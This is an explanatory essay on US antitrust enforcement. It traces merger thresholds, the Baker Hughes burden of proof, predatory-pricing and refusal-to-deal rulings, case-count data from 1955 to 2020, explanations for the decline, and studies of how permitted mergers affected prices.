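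In 2010 the agencies raised the thresholds themselves, presuming harm only if a merger left the HHI above 2,500 and added more than 200 points. The example was no longer close to meeting that test. A merger between two of six equal firms, which raises the HHI from 1,667 to 2,222, also fell short, though it would have been presumed harmful for the previous 28 years. A merger between two of five equal firms was still presumed harmful.

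The Department of Justice (2010) said the revision reflected "actual practices" and was not meant to change the direction of policy. A law firm's comparison on the legal website Mondaq also found the new thresholds closer to what the agencies did. This is probably right, but it means enforcement had already loosened. According to PYMNTS (2023), Baxter kept strictly to the 1982 thresholds. At some point between then and 2010, the agencies stopped challenging many mergers that exceeded their own published thresholds.

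Some supporters of tougher enforcement welcomed the 2010 guidelines. The American Antitrust Institute (2018), an advocacy group, had asked in 2008 for the return of a presumption against large mergers in concentrated markets, and it considered the guidelines a commendable response. FTC commissioner Thomas Rosch was more critical. The law firm Parker Poe (2010) reported that he thought that models based on prices and profit margins could support evidence but not replace it, and that the guidelines gave courts little help.

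The agencies also became more willing, at least in their written guidelines, to consider claims of cost savings. In 1982 the Justice Department refused to consider such claims except in extraordinary cases, because they were "far easier to allege than to prove". Like Bork, it preferred to leave room for efficient mergers by setting thresholds that most deals would pass. A 1997 revision accepted savings as a defense if they could be achieved only through the merger and were large enough to prevent harm to buyers, which put consumer welfare ahead of total welfare. The defense fails in Williamson's example, where costs fall to $8 but the price rises from $10 to $11.

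### Baker Hughes and the burden of proof

In court, the strength of the presumption depends on how much evidence the companies need to defeat it. The leading decision on that question is *U.S. v. Baker Hughes, Inc.* (1990), from the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. Appeals courts have made most of the working law on mergers because the Supreme Court has rarely examined the substance of a merger since the mid-1970s. Clarence Thomas wrote the opinion in *Baker Hughes* the year before he joined the Supreme Court, and Ruth Bader Ginsburg was on the panel.

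The case concerned a plan by Tamrock, a Finnish maker of hard-rock drilling machines, to buy its French rival Secoma. From 1986 to 1988 Tamrock averaged 40.8 percent of US sales and Secoma 17.5 percent, and the merger raised the HHI from 2,878 to 4,303. The government lost, even though few mergers exceed the thresholds by so much.

Thomas described a merger trial in three steps.

1. The government shows that the merger would produce undue concentration in a market. This creates a presumption of harm.
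2. The companies must produce evidence that the presumption is wrong in this case. They can attack the market-share figures or give other reasons to expect competition to continue.
3. If their evidence is good enough, the presumption drops out, and the government must produce further evidence of harm.

The government bears the burden of persuasion throughout, so it loses if the judge remains undecided. In the drilling case, it offered nothing new at the third step.

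The companies' best evidence was the small size of the market. American buyers bought only 22 of the machines in 1986, 43 in 1987 and 38 in 1988, so one large order could move a seller from last place to first. Secoma had sold none in 1983 or 1984 but led the market by 1989. The buyers were mining companies that spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on each machine and collected confidential bids. Two more manufacturers had just entered the market. But customers tended to return to the same supplier, and some foreign manufacturers had tried to enter and failed. After weighing the evidence on both sides, the trial judge expected competition to survive, and the D.C. Circuit accepted that finding.

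The government had asked for a stricter rule, under which companies would have to show clearly that entry would be "quick and effective". The word "clearly" came from Brennan's opinion in the Philadelphia bank case. Thomas acknowledged that the Supreme Court had never overruled that decision, but thought *General Dynamics* and later rulings had lightened the companies' burden. He argued that the government can easily produce concentration figures, so if companies had to disprove harm clearly, they would in effect bear the burden of proof for the whole case.

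The presumption still matters after the ruling. Thomas added that a stronger initial case requires a stronger answer, and a company with no good answer still loses. But the example merger barely exceeds the 1992 thresholds, so fairly modest evidence that new competitors are likely to enter the market could rebut the presumption. Government lawyers would then need customers' testimony, internal documents or an economist's estimate of the price increase, and they have to collect this evidence before they know whether the judge will require it.

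Thomas's choice in *Baker Hughes* depended on his view that market shares alone are too little evidence to decide a case. That view doesn't follow from the consumer-welfare standard. Both sides were arguing about whether buyers would pay more, and a judge who cares only about buyers could still prefer Brennan's rule, believing that predictions about entry are unreliable and that a simple presumption protects buyers better.

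### Predatory pricing

The Court's concern about mistaken rulings had a stronger effect on cases about the conduct of large firms, most clearly in those about low prices. In predatory pricing, a firm sells at a loss until its rivals leave the market and then raises its price. This is difficult for a court to identify because the first stage looks the same as ordinary competition.

In *Matsushita Electric Industrial Co., Ltd. v. Zenith Radio Corp.* (1986), American television makers accused 21 Japanese or Japanese-controlled companies of conspiring for twenty years to charge high prices in Japan and very low ones in the United States. The Court held, five to four, that such a claim cannot go to trial unless the plaintiff has evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that the companies acted independently. The majority found the alleged plan implausible because the companies would have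 had to take losses for two decades in the hope of a monopoly they still did not have, since Zenith and RCA remained the two largest sellers. Relying partly on Bork, the majority wrote that predatory schemes are "rarely tried, and even more rarely successful".

The rule was meant for the stage after both sides have exchanged evidence. The antitrust lawyer Jarod Bona writes in *Should Venture-Capital Backed Or Foreign-Funded Companies Worry About Predatory-Pricing-Antitrust Claims?* that many trial judges have mistakenly applied it at the start of a case, before plaintiffs have seen the defendants' documents.

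*Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (1993) set the current tests for predatory pricing. The plaintiff must prove that the firm priced below an appropriate measure of its costs and had a reasonable prospect of recovering its losses later by charging more than the competitive price. For this second requirement, called recoupment, the Court asks for a "dangerous probability" of recovery in Section 2 cases.

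Suppose a product costs $10 to make and its competitive price is also $10. A dominant firm faces a new rival and cuts its price to $8 for a year. It sells 1,000 units a month and loses $24,000 over the year. After the rival closes, the firm charges $12, sells 900 units a month, and earns $1,800 a month more than it would under competition. It needs a little over 13 months to recover its losses, or slightly longer with interest.

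If new competitors would take three years to arrive, the plan is profitable and a plaintiff can meet both tests. If they would arrive after six months, the firm recovers only $10,800, and the claim fails even though the rival is gone. In the second case, buyers saved more during the price war than they lost afterward. The recoupment test therefore follows fairly directly from the consumer-welfare goal. A judge who wanted to preserve independent firms for their own sake would not require it.

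The below-cost test is different because it can defeat a claim even when buyers may be worse off in the long run. Suppose the rival's costs are $11 and the dominant firm cuts its price only to $10.50. The rival still closes and the price still rises to $12, but the claim fails because $10.50 is above the dominant firm's cost. The Court recognized that prices above cost can sometimes exclude competitors, but it held that judges usually cannot separate harmful cuts from legitimate ones without discouraging firms from lowering prices. Concern about judicial error therefore overrides the goal of consumer welfare in some cases where the two conflict.

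The facts of *Brooke Group* show how demanding the tests are when combined. Liggett had introduced generic cigarettes in 1980 at about 30 percent below the list price of branded ones. When generics reached 4 percent of the market, Brown & Williamson entered with deeper discounts. The Court accepted that a jury could find that Brown & Williamson had sold below cost for 18 months and had meant to make Liggett raise its prices. But only six companies made nearly all American cigarettes, and Brown & Williamson could recover its losses only if the others silently went along with higher prices. The Court saw no adequate evidence that they would, and upheld the trial judge's decision to set aside the jury's verdict for Liggett. Bork represented Brown & Williamson. Liggett's lawyer was Phillip Areeda, who with Donald Turner had proposed a cost-based test for predatory pricing in 1975.

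### The cost of a wrong ruling

A hypothetical example with 100 price cuts that rivals call predatory illustrates the argument about mistakes. Each honest cut saves buyers $10, and each predatory one eventually costs them $50. A court correctly condemns 80 percent of the predatory cuts but also wrongly condemns 20 percent of the honest ones. If 10 of the 100 cuts are predatory, the court saves buyers $400 and costs them $180. If only 2 are predatory, it saves them $80 and costs them $196, so buyers would be better off if it heard none of the cases.

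So much depends on how common predation is, and the majority in *Matsushita* relied on what it called a consensus of commentators that it is rare. That was weak support. Economists have since modeled several ways predation can be profitable, such as when a firm that operates in many markets ruins one entrant to scare off others. The small number of proven cases is also weak evidence, because a demanding test would keep that number small even if predation were common. The majority had stronger evidence about the television makers, whose alleged plan had failed for twenty years.

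In 2004 the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to a monopolist that refuses to help its competitors. In *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP*, a customer of a rival phone company complained that Verizon had been slow to give rivals the access to its local network that a 1996 telecommunications law required. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that antitrust law does not normally require a monopolist to share what it has built. The Court had made an exception in 1985, when a ski company ended a voluntary and apparently profitable arrangement to sell a joint ticket with a smaller neighbor. Verizon, however, had never chosen to rent out the parts of its network at issue. A plaintiff in a refusal-to-deal case therefore usually needs to show that the monopolist ended a voluntary arrangement and gave up profit to hurt a competitor.

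Scalia then weighed the benefits of a lawsuit against its costs. He considered the benefits slight because telephone regulators had already fined Verizon. The costs included "false positives", rulings that discourage lawful conduct by mistaking it for monopolization. The Heritage Foundation's *Justice Scalia, Monopolization, and Economic Efficiency* praises the opinion for putting these errors at the center of the analysis.

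The benefits of an antitrust suit in that calculation depended on regulation. They are larger where no agency supervises the monopolist, because a suit may then be the only remedy. Yet judges have also applied the limits on refusal-to-deal claims to unregulated industries. In 2013 a federal appeals court relied on them to reject a claim that Microsoft had unlawfully withdrawn technical information from Novell, a software rival.

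A consumer-welfare argument supports part of *Trinko*. If a firm must share every successful investment, it has less reason to invest, and buyers lose the product. But consumer welfare can also justify requiring a firm to share when access would bring in competitors who lower prices. Judges can't tell which effect is larger from the consumer-welfare goal alone. Scalia's opinion relied on doubts that they could determine this, or supervise the terms of sharing if they ordered it.

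### American Express and two-sided platforms

*Ohio v. American Express Co.* (2018) added a requirement for cases involving some businesses that serve two groups of customers. American Express charges shops a fee for each purchase and gives cardholders rewards. Its contracts barred shops from steering customers toward cards with lower fees. The trial judge found that the ban had let the company raise its fees repeatedly without losing many shops, and ruled for the government under Section 1.

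The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. Thomas, again writing the opinion, held that shops and cardholders belonged in a single market because a card network cannot sell a transaction to one without also selling it to the other. The government therefore had to show harm to the two groups taken together. If a shop's fee on a $100 purchase rises from $2 to $3 and the cardholder gets an extra 60 cents in rewards, the price of the transaction rises by 40 cents. Even that increase does not prove harm without evidence that the price exceeds the competitive level. The number of card transactions had grown over the period, and Thomas saw no proof that competition would have produced more.

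Counting the rewards is consistent with a standard that protects buyers, since cardholders are buyers too. But the Court could have left American Express to prove that benefit as a defense. Instead, it required the government to weigh the effects on both sides at the outset, another rule about proof that helps defendants whenever the figures are hard to obtain. Justice Stephen Breyer objected in dissent that products are usually placed in the same market because buyers can substitute one for the other, and the services sold to shops and cardholders are not substitutes. Shops also pass card fees on in their prices, so people who pay in cash bear some of the cost and get no rewards. The majority limited its rule to platforms where both sides take part in the same transaction, so a newspaper that sells advertisements to businesses and news to readers still operates in two separate markets for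 antitrust purposes.

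## Whether enforcement fell: the record from 1955 to 2020

Court rulings since the 1970s made several kinds of antitrust case harder to win. After 1980 the DOJ filed about half as many civil antitrust cases a year as before, and very few against dominant firms. However, the agencies have challenged a growing share of the mergers reported to them since the late 1980s, and they have won most of their merger trials since 2000.

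### Fewer civil cases

*The Political Economy of the Decline of Antitrust Enforcement* (Lancieri, Posner and Zingales, 2022) makes the fullest argument that enforcement declined, combining other researchers' counts of cases with new data. (This Posner is the law professor Eric Posner, not the Richard Posner who argued *Von's*.) One of those counts, by Joseph Gallo and co-authors, covers the DOJ's antitrust cases from 1955 to 1997.

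| DOJ cases per year | 1955–1979 | 1980–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| All antitrust cases | 52 | 77 |
| Criminal | 21 | 61 |
| Civil | 31 | 16 |
| Against Fortune 500 companies | 21 | 6 |
| Monopolization, exclusionary practices and vertical restrictions | about 9 | about 1 |

The last row comes from totals of at least 221 cases in the first 25 years and 22 in the next 18.

The department as a whole became busier after 1980, mostly because it prosecuted more price fixing, often by fairly small companies. The rise in criminal cases is hard to interpret, since Congress made price fixing a felony only in 1974, and in 1978 the department first offered leniency to companies that confessed. The shift toward price-fixing cases is close to what Bork had recommended, and someone who agreed with him could read the table as showing that the department had stopped bringing bad cases. The figures show that the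 department largely gave up one kind of work, but not whether buyers were worse off as a result.

The FTC's record is similar. By William Kovacic's counts, complaints about vertical restraints fell from an average of 3.5 a year in 1961–1980 to 0.85 a year in 1981–2000. Monopolization complaints, already rare, fell from 0.7 a year to 0.3, or from about 14 in the first twenty years to about 6 in the second. Complaints about agreements between competitors rose from 1.9 a year to 7.1.

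The steepest fall was in cases under the Robinson-Patman Act of 1936, which restricts suppliers from giving large buyers discounts that they don't give small ones. The FTC went from bringing 19 of these cases a year to almost none. Under the consumer-welfare standard, it is doubtful that this was a loss, because many of the cases protected small shops from cheaper rivals. Any total that includes them therefore overstates how much protection consumers lost. The fall in monopolization cases is better evidence for critics of modern enforcement, because even Bork thought the law should stop dominant firms from deliberately driving out rivals.

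Tania Babina and co-authors found that the number of antitrust suits filed by the DOJ continued to fall, from about 100 a year in the early 1980s to slightly more than 25 in 2018. Private suits in federal court also fell, from about 1,500 a year at their peak in the 1970s and early 1980s to a little over 500 by 2010. One cause was a 1977 Supreme Court ruling that stopped most people who buy through a middleman from suing the original seller for damages.

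Lancieri and colleagues think these counts understate the decline, because the economy grew nearly sixfold in real terms between 1960 and 2021. But GDP is a rough basis for comparison, since a larger economy may have larger firms rather than more of them, and a single suit against a company like IBM can affect most of an industry.

### When the fall began

Vivek Ghosal tried to date the change using the cases the DOJ filed between 1958 and 2002. He split the series at every year except those in the first and last 15 percent of the period, and compared the average number of cases before and after each split. The year with the clearest difference is the estimated break.

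Civil cases as a whole began to fall in 1972, as did monopolization cases under Section 2. Merger cases, measured as a share of all US mergers, began to fall in 1974. Cases under Section 1 did not begin to fall until 1981, and criminal cases rose from 1979.

The year 1972 was the end of a peak in enforcement. In its platform that year, the Republican Party boasted that the government had filed 87 antitrust cases in fiscal 1972, more than in any earlier year. Some fall from that level was likely under any policy, but a return to normal would not explain why the number of cases stayed low for the next three decades.

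### Staff and budgets

A lack of money cannot have caused the break of 1972, because the agencies' antitrust budgets grew faster than the economy from 1955 to 1980. The budgets then fell sharply during Ronald Reagan's first term. From 1940 to 1980 the FTC had one full-time employee for every $3 billion to $4 billion of real GDP. By 1990 it had one for every $9 billion, and by 2013 one for every $12 billion. The FTC's economics bureau also lost about 115 positions during the 1980s, roughly half of them because the agency cut back its research on industries. These losses came just as courts were beginning to expect more economic evidence, which made each case more expensive.

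In 1989 Congress began charging companies a fee to file a merger notice, intending the money to protect enforcement from further cuts. A few years later it cut the agencies' ordinary funding and used the fees to replace it. In the early 2000s, fees paid for the Antitrust Division's entire budget.

Macher and colleagues use the same kind of data and report that the agencies' combined budgets rose after inflation between 1982 and 2021. Both statements are correct, since a budget can grow in real terms but more slowly than the economy. For merger review, it is probably best to compare budgets with the number and difficulty of the deals, which neither GDP nor inflation measures well.

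### More challenges to reported mergers

The main evidence against a general decline is about mergers. In *The Evolution of Merger Enforcement Intensity*, Mayo and Macher found that the likelihood of the agencies challenging a proposed deal more than doubled between 1979 and 2017, after allowing for the number of deals that companies reported. The agencies brought more challenges when their budgets were larger, and the upward trend was larger than any difference between Republican and Democratic administrations.

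With two co-authors, they later extended the data to 2021. From 1982 through that year, companies reported 84,985 mergers and the agencies challenged 1,477 of them, about 37 a year. The agencies challenged less than 1 percent of reported mergers in the late 1980s and more than 2 percent in recent years.

This count is wider than Gallo's or Ghosal's, which included only cases filed in court. It also includes settlements, and deals that the companies changed or dropped after an agency announced that it would object. The difference is large because most merger disputes now end in one of these ways. The agencies challenged 42 mergers in fiscal 2015, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Trends in Merger Investigations and Enforcement at U.S. Antitrust Agencies* (2017). They settled 60 percent of these, the companies abandoned or restructured 33 percent, and only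 7 percent, or three deals, led to court proceedings. Before the HSR Act, the government often learned of a merger too late to negotiate, so comparing only court cases across the decades makes recent merger enforcement look weaker than it is.

Lancieri and colleagues write that the share of mergers challenged has "dropped dramatically in recent years". That can be true even if the share is still well above its level in the late 1980s. Cornerstone Research's *Trends in Merger Investigations and Enforcement at the U.S. Antitrust Agencies* shows, for example, that companies reported more deals in fiscal 2019 than the year before while the number of challenges hardly changed, so the share fell slightly.

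### The 2001 reporting threshold

The challenge rate also depends on which deals companies have to report. In December 2000 Congress raised the basic size threshold for reporting from $15 million to $50 million, effective February 2001. The change took up four pages of a 320-page spending bill. Supporters said it would free the agencies' staff from reading notices of small, harmless deals.

A change like this can raise the challenge rate while enforcement falls. Suppose companies report 4,000 deals and the agencies challenge 40, or 1 percent. A new threshold then exempts 2,000 small deals, including 8 that the agencies would have challenged. They now challenge 32 of the remaining 2,000, or 1.6 percent. The rate has risen by more than half, although the agencies treat reported deals as before and eight harmful mergers go through without review. Macher and colleagues adjust for the change by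 treating the years after 2000 separately. This removes the artificial jump from their trend, but it can't recover the exempted deals, which are missing from the counts of both challenges and reported deals.

The economist Thomas Wollmann found that after 2001, investigations of the newly exempt mergers fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors in that size range rose sharply. Section 7 still applied to these deals, but companies seem to have noticed that nobody was checking them.

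Small deals can have large effects in local markets. In later work on dialysis clinics, Wollmann found that unchallenged mergers raised the hospitalization rate by 3.1 percentage points and lowered the survival rate by 1.6 to 2.0 points. Colleen Cunningham and two co-authors estimated that 5.3 to 7.4 percent of pharmaceutical acquisitions were meant to prevent future competition, and that a disproportionate number of these were priced just below the reporting threshold. Lancieri and colleagues cite both findings but still call the 2001 change marginal. Wollmann's results suggest that it weakened merger control more than marginally.

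### Inferring the courts' standard from 86 trials

A rising challenge rate might only mean that the agencies had become more ambitious, so Macher and colleagues examined whether judges had also changed, using the 86 mergers that went through a full trial between 1982 and 2021. The agencies won about 35 percent of the trials decided in the 1990s, 71 percent in the 2000s and 81 percent in the 2010s.

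Win rates alone are poor evidence because clear cases tend to settle, so the paper models the choice between settling and going to trial. In the model, an agency offers to drop its objection if the companies make a change that removes the harm, such as selling a factory. The companies accept if the modified merger is worth more to them than the chance of winning approval for the original merger in court, after legal costs. The model also assumes that the most harmful mergers are the most profitable, because both the harm and the profit come from higher prices.

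Two hypothetical mergers would each be worth $40 million to the companies on the agency's terms. Without those terms, the milder merger would be worth $100 million and the more harmful one $200 million. A trial costs the companies $10 million. If they have a 60 percent chance of winning the milder case and a 40 percent chance of winning the more harmful one, going to trial has an expected value of $50 million and $70 million respectively. Both exceed $40 million, so the companies go to trial in both cases, and the agency wins half the time on average.

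Now suppose the courts become stricter, and the companies' chances of winning fall to 45 percent for the milder merger and 30 percent for the more harmful one. Companies in the milder merger settle, because a trial is worth only $35 million to them. A trial is worth $50 million to companies in the more harmful merger, so they still fight, and the agency wins 70 percent of the time. In this example, stricter courts lead to fewer trials and a higher win rate for the government.

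The actual figures follow this pattern. About 14 percent of challenged mergers went to a full trial in the 1980s, compared with only 4 to 5 percent in later decades. The paper estimated challenge, trial and verdict together to correct for selection at each stage, and concluded that judges had become more favorable to enforcement. The party of the president who appointed the judge made no measurable difference.

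Defenders of current policy often cite this result, sometimes carelessly. *Lax Merger Enforcement Is a Myth*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets, reports that challenged mergers became more likely to go to trial and takes this as a sign of stricter courts. The study behind the result found that challenged mergers became less likely to go to trial, and in its model more trials would point to laxer courts.

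The inference has two weaknesses. The upward trend in government wins is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, which is not surprising with 86 cases. More seriously, if judges became more lenient, companies might attempt much worse mergers, and the agencies might then win more trials and obtain more settlements despite the weaker standard. The paper acknowledges that this would produce the same figures, but considers it unlikely because mergers within a single industry became a smaller share of all reported deals, falling to 4 percent in 2021. That is some evidence, but industry categories don't show whether the merging firms were close rivals or rarely competed.

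The agencies may also have become more selective. In the model, they challenge the worst mergers first, and as many as their resources allow. If they were avoiding risky cases for some other reason, they would win more often in front of the same judges. Carl Shapiro and Howard Shelanski compared the mergers that went to court in 2000–2010 with those of 2010–2020 and found that the HHI levels the government alleged had fallen slightly, so the agencies were not limiting themselves to increasingly extreme cases. However, this comparison leaves out the 1990s, so it does not test whether the agencies became more selective between the 1990s and the 2000s, when the win rate doubled.

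### Why a decline and a recovery can both be real

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies cover different periods. Ghosal's series for merger cases dropped in 1974. Mayo and Macher's data begin in 1979, and the data on trials in 1982, so both start after the drop and measure a rise from a low level. In 1966 Justice Stewart complained that the government always won its merger cases, but in the 1990s it lost about two-thirds of its merger trials. Courts that rule for the government 81 percent of the time are stricter than those of the 1990s, but they are not applying the law of *Von's*, under which an 8.9 percent share could be unlawful.

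The two sides are also partly describing different parts of the law. An increase in merger challenges doesn't show how the government treats dominant firms that exclude their rivals. Outside merger law, there is little sign that courts have become friendlier to plaintiffs. Michael Carrier reviewed 222 antitrust cases that federal courts decided under the rule of reason and found that plaintiffs lost 221.

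The hardest part of the comparison is accounting for mergers that companies never propose. When the law is strict, companies drop many mergers before announcing them, so those mergers do not appear in the figures. Suppose that under a strict rule companies propose 1,000 mergers and the agencies challenge 10. The rule is then loosened, and companies propose 50 more that their lawyers would previously have advised against. The agencies challenge 15 of these in addition to the original 10. The challenge rate has risen from 1 percent to 2.4 percent, even though 35 doubtful mergers that the strict rule would have deterred have gone through.

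The mix of proposed mergers affects the share that the agencies challenge. Kwoka (2019) used FTC data to sort about 1,300 merger investigations from 1996 to 2011 by the number of significant competitors that would remain. The FTC challenged nearly every merger that would have left a single firm, and a smaller share of those that would have left more. If a larger share of proposed mergers would leave only two or three firms, the agencies will challenge a larger share of deals even if they are no stricter than before.

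No one has a reliable count of the mergers that companies considered and gave up, so the evidence for a fall in civil cases against large firms is stronger than the evidence that merger enforcement rose or fell. Merger enforcement probably loosened a great deal between the late 1960s and the 1980s, and judges probably became somewhat more willing later to block the mergers that agencies challenged. It is uncertain whether that made up for much of the earlier loosening, and for deals below the reporting threshold it probably didn't.

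### Ideas, business influence or politics

If Ghosal's dates are right, *The Antitrust Paradox* cannot have started the decline, because the breaks in civil, monopolization and merger cases came four to six years before its publication. Bork's argument was older than the book, and lawyers and economists had been discussing Chicago School ideas for years. But in the early 1970s those ideas had not yet changed much Supreme Court doctrine, so the DOJ began filing fewer cases before the courts made them hard to win.

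Lancieri and colleagues attribute most of the decline in enforcement to business. They first try to rule out voters as the cause. In surveys, the share of Americans who said the country's largest companies should be broken up rose from 38 percent in 1959 to 53 percent in 1981. Congress passed no major law to narrow antitrust. Reagan administration officials considered seeking the repeal of Section 7, but a presidential aide warned of "legislative and political risks" and they never sent Congress a bill. Except for a few, such as William Baxter, nominees to run the agencies did not tell the Senate that they intended to enforce the law less. Their confirmation hearings shrank from an average of 62 minutes under Carter to 26 under Obama.

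Corporations had reasons to become more politically active in the 1970s. Returns on corporate assets had peaked at 16 percent in 1966 and averaged 9.4 percent in the first six years of the 1970s. Imports were rising, and the government was trying to break up IBM and AT&T. In 1971 Lewis Powell, a corporate lawyer who joined the Supreme Court soon afterward, urged the US Chamber of Commerce to defend business in politics and in court. Corporations set up many political action committees, which raise money for candidates, and from 1976 they helped pay for economics courses that many federal judges attended. Before 1976, outside groups filed an average of 0.41 briefs per Supreme Court antitrust case. From 1976 to 2013 they filed an average of 4.35, and most of the groups opposed enforcement.

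The paper acknowledges that it has no direct evidence that lobbying reduced enforcement. One study found that appeals court judges who attended the judges' courses voted more often against regulators and antitrust claims, but a study of trial judges did not confirm this. Timing is also nearly as much of a problem for the business influence explanation as it is for the one based on Bork's book. Corporate committees overtook those of labor unions between 1974 and 1976, and the Chamber opened its litigation center in 1977, both after the breaks of 1972 and 1974. Business pressure may have helped keep enforcement low for decades, but it explains less well why the fall began when it did.

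Three antitrust scholars replied to the paper. The law professor Eleanor Fox accepts that corporate money played a large part in the change, but objects to calling it a decline in enforcement. In her view, the agencies worked as hard as their budgets from Congress allowed, but the law shrank. Her account fits the later decades, when a monopolization case had to meet the standards in *Brooke Group* and *Trinko*, but it doesn't explain why the number of monopolization cases fell in the 1970s, well before those rulings. Fox also doubts that opinion polls reveal much. She thinks people who distrust big companies may still not want to pay higher prices to have smaller ones, and that most of the public has no view on antitrust doctrine.

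Jonathan Baker, another law professor, places the main change between 1977 and 1993, later than Ghosal's breaks, because he is describing the rules rather than the number of cases. His earlier paper, *Competition Policy as a Political Bargain* (2005), offers a different explanation, treating antitrust as a compromise between consumers and producers, both of whom gain from a growing economy. When the governing coalition moved from the center-left to the center-right, the terms shifted toward business, but the compromise survived. This explains why no administration tried to abolish antitrust, which business capture alone does not. It is less clear why the coalition moved. Eric Posner argues that business influence was a large part of the reason, in which case the two explanations overlap.

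Hovenkamp (2024), in *The Surprising Culprit Behind Declining US Antitrust Enforcement*, points to small business instead. A lawyer for a wholesale grocers' association drafted the Robinson-Patman Act, and small druggists lobbied for laws that let manufacturers fix retail prices. On this account, part of the decline was the end of a policy that had kept prices high to benefit small firms. Both too much and too little enforcement can raise prices, so Hovenkamp would judge each rule by its effect on output and prices rather than by the number of cases it produces. The argument is persuasive for Robinson-Patman cases and some mergers of the 1960s, but less so for monopolization, where buyers are often the victims.

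Baker's best evidence against capture is that economic ideas favorable to enforcement also influenced the law. The 1992 merger guidelines recognized that a merger of two close rivals can let the new firm raise prices even if the remaining competitors do not. The agencies have since won several merger trials with that theory. Posner replies that courts acknowledge the newer economics but hardly ever rule for plaintiffs because of it. His claim largely matches the record on vertical arrangements and the conduct of dominant firms, but the government's victories in the 2000s and 2010s support Baker on mergers between competitors.

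## What the permitted mergers did to prices and output

Bringing fewer cases leaves buyers less protected only if harmful mergers and practices went ahead as a result. For mergers, economists check this by measuring how prices changed after deals the agencies allowed. Most published studies found that prices rose. The most systematic study, which covered groceries and household goods, found an average effect close to zero, but prices rose or fell by several percent after many of the mergers.

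### How a merger retrospective works

Economists call this kind of study a merger retrospective. Suppose two coffee companies merge, and over the next two years their average price rises from $5.00 to $5.50 a pack in cities where both sold coffee. Some of that increase may come from more expensive beans, so the researcher also looks at a control group, such as cities where only one of the companies sold coffee, and finds that the price there rose from $5.00 to $5.30. The 20-cent difference between the two increases, or 4 percent of the old price, is the estimated effect of the merger.

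The estimate is right only if prices in the two groups of cities would have moved together without the merger. Rival brands are a convenient control group because they use the same beans, but rivals may also raise their prices after a merger weakens competition, which makes the merger's effect look too small. Results also vary with the method. *Did Robert Bork Understate the Competitive Impact of Mergers?* (Ashenfelter, Hosken and Weinberg, 2014) lists four estimates of how the 1986 merger of Northwest and Republic Airlines affected fares: increases of 9.5, 7.2 and 5.6 percent, and a decrease of 1.8 percent.

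Control groups become less reliable over time, so most retrospective merger studies measure only short-run effects. This can make a merger look worse than it is, because a company can use market power immediately, while cost savings take longer. When Miller and Coors combined their US brewing operations in 2008, Coors had only two American breweries and could save on shipping by using Miller's plants. Ashenfelter and his co-authors compared local markets and found that higher concentration soon raised beer prices and that shorter shipping distances began to lower them about 18 months later. In the average market, the two effects almost exactly canceled out.

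But a comparison between local markets cannot detect a price increase that happens everywhere at once. In 2017 Nathan Miller and Matthew Weinberg, who had also worked on the first study, found that beer prices had jumped just after the deal, both at the merged company and at its main rival, Anheuser-Busch. They concluded that the two companies had begun to compete less hard.

### Kwoka's compilation and the FTC economists' reply

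Ashenfelter and colleagues reviewed 49 retrospectives published over 30 years, and 36 of them found price increases. Several found increases even in markets that still had Bork's minimum of three significant rivals, for example after the appliance maker Whirlpool bought Maytag. But in a study of five consumer products, pancake syrup had the largest rise in concentration and no price increase. Ashenfelter and colleagues still credit Bork's general approach with improving merger policy, because the mergers the government was fighting when he wrote were probably lowering prices.

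Kwoka (2018), in *Reviving Merger Control*, judges current policy more harshly, relying partly on his 2014 book, which combined the results of many retrospectives. According to Mariuzzo, Ormosi and Havell (2016), in *What can merger retrospectives tell us?*, the book drew on 60 studies covering 46 mergers and a few looser arrangements. On average, prices rose by 4 to 5 percent. They rose by 7.05 percent even where the agencies had made the companies sell part of the business, and by 16.03 percent where the companies had only promised to behave in certain ways. Kwoka concluded that the agencies allowed too many harmful mergers, used remedies that did not work, and had become more lenient over time.

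Two FTC economists, Vita and Osinski, disputed these conclusions in *John Kwoka's Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies*. After Kwoka replied, Vita continued the argument in *Kwoka's Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies* (2018). The figures on remedies came from only ten cases, and Kwoka agreed that three did not belong among them. Some cases in Kwoka's book dated from the 1970s, and other government bodies, such as the Transportation Department, had decided some of them.

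Vita also objected to Kwoka's averages. If one study finds an increase of 10 percent with a standard error of 8 points, and another finds 1 percent with a standard error of 1 point, the simple average is 5.5 percent. The usual method gives more weight to precise estimates by weighting each one by one over its squared standard error, which produces an average of 1.1 percent. Kwoka answered that this method does not suit economics, and Vita listed several economic papers that use it. More seriously, Kwoka gave no standard errors for his averages, so readers cannot tell whether 7 percent is reliably different from zero. On whether the agencies had grown more lenient, Vita found that they had cleared half of the transactions in the full sample in both the 1980s and the 2000s.

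Vita was defending his own agency, but he is right that the samples are too small to support Kwoka's claims about remedies and about a trend. Mariuzzo and his co-authors applied Kwoka's procedure to European mergers and found no average price increase after mergers with remedies, though they warn against comparing the two samples. Vita's criticism is less of a problem for the simpler finding that some mergers raised prices after the agencies allowed them. Ashenfelter and colleagues, one of them an FTC economist, also found this.

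Neither review can establish how common such mergers are, because researchers choose mergers that were controversial or for which price data are easy to get, as in airlines, banking, hospitals and gasoline. Almost a quarter of the individual mergers in Kwoka's sample were between publishers of academic journals.

### Large mergers in packaged goods

*Merger Effects and Antitrust Enforcement* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Stillerman, 2023) reduced this problem by studying all large mergers in consumer packaged goods, the food, household and health products that supermarkets sell. The final version, which the *American Economic Review* published in 2026, covers 47 deals in 129 product markets between 2006 and 2017, according to the Kogod School of Business. The economists used checkout data to compare prices in the same areas before and after each merger, and adjusted for seasons and the cost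 of ingredients. Where they could, they used areas in which the merging companies sold almost nothing as a control group.

The average effect on prices was between -0.6 and 1.0 percent, depending on the method. The standard deviation was between 4.0 and 7.5 percentage points, so individual mergers often had much larger effects. If the effects followed a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 6 points, about one merger in five would raise prices by more than 5 percent.

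A small average price change across permitted mergers does not show that enforcement is strict. Suppose an agency allows nine mergers that each lower prices by 2 percent and one that raises them by 15 percent. The average is a decrease of 0.3 percent, but the agency should still have blocked the tenth merger. Strictness depends on the most harmful merger the agency would knowingly allow.

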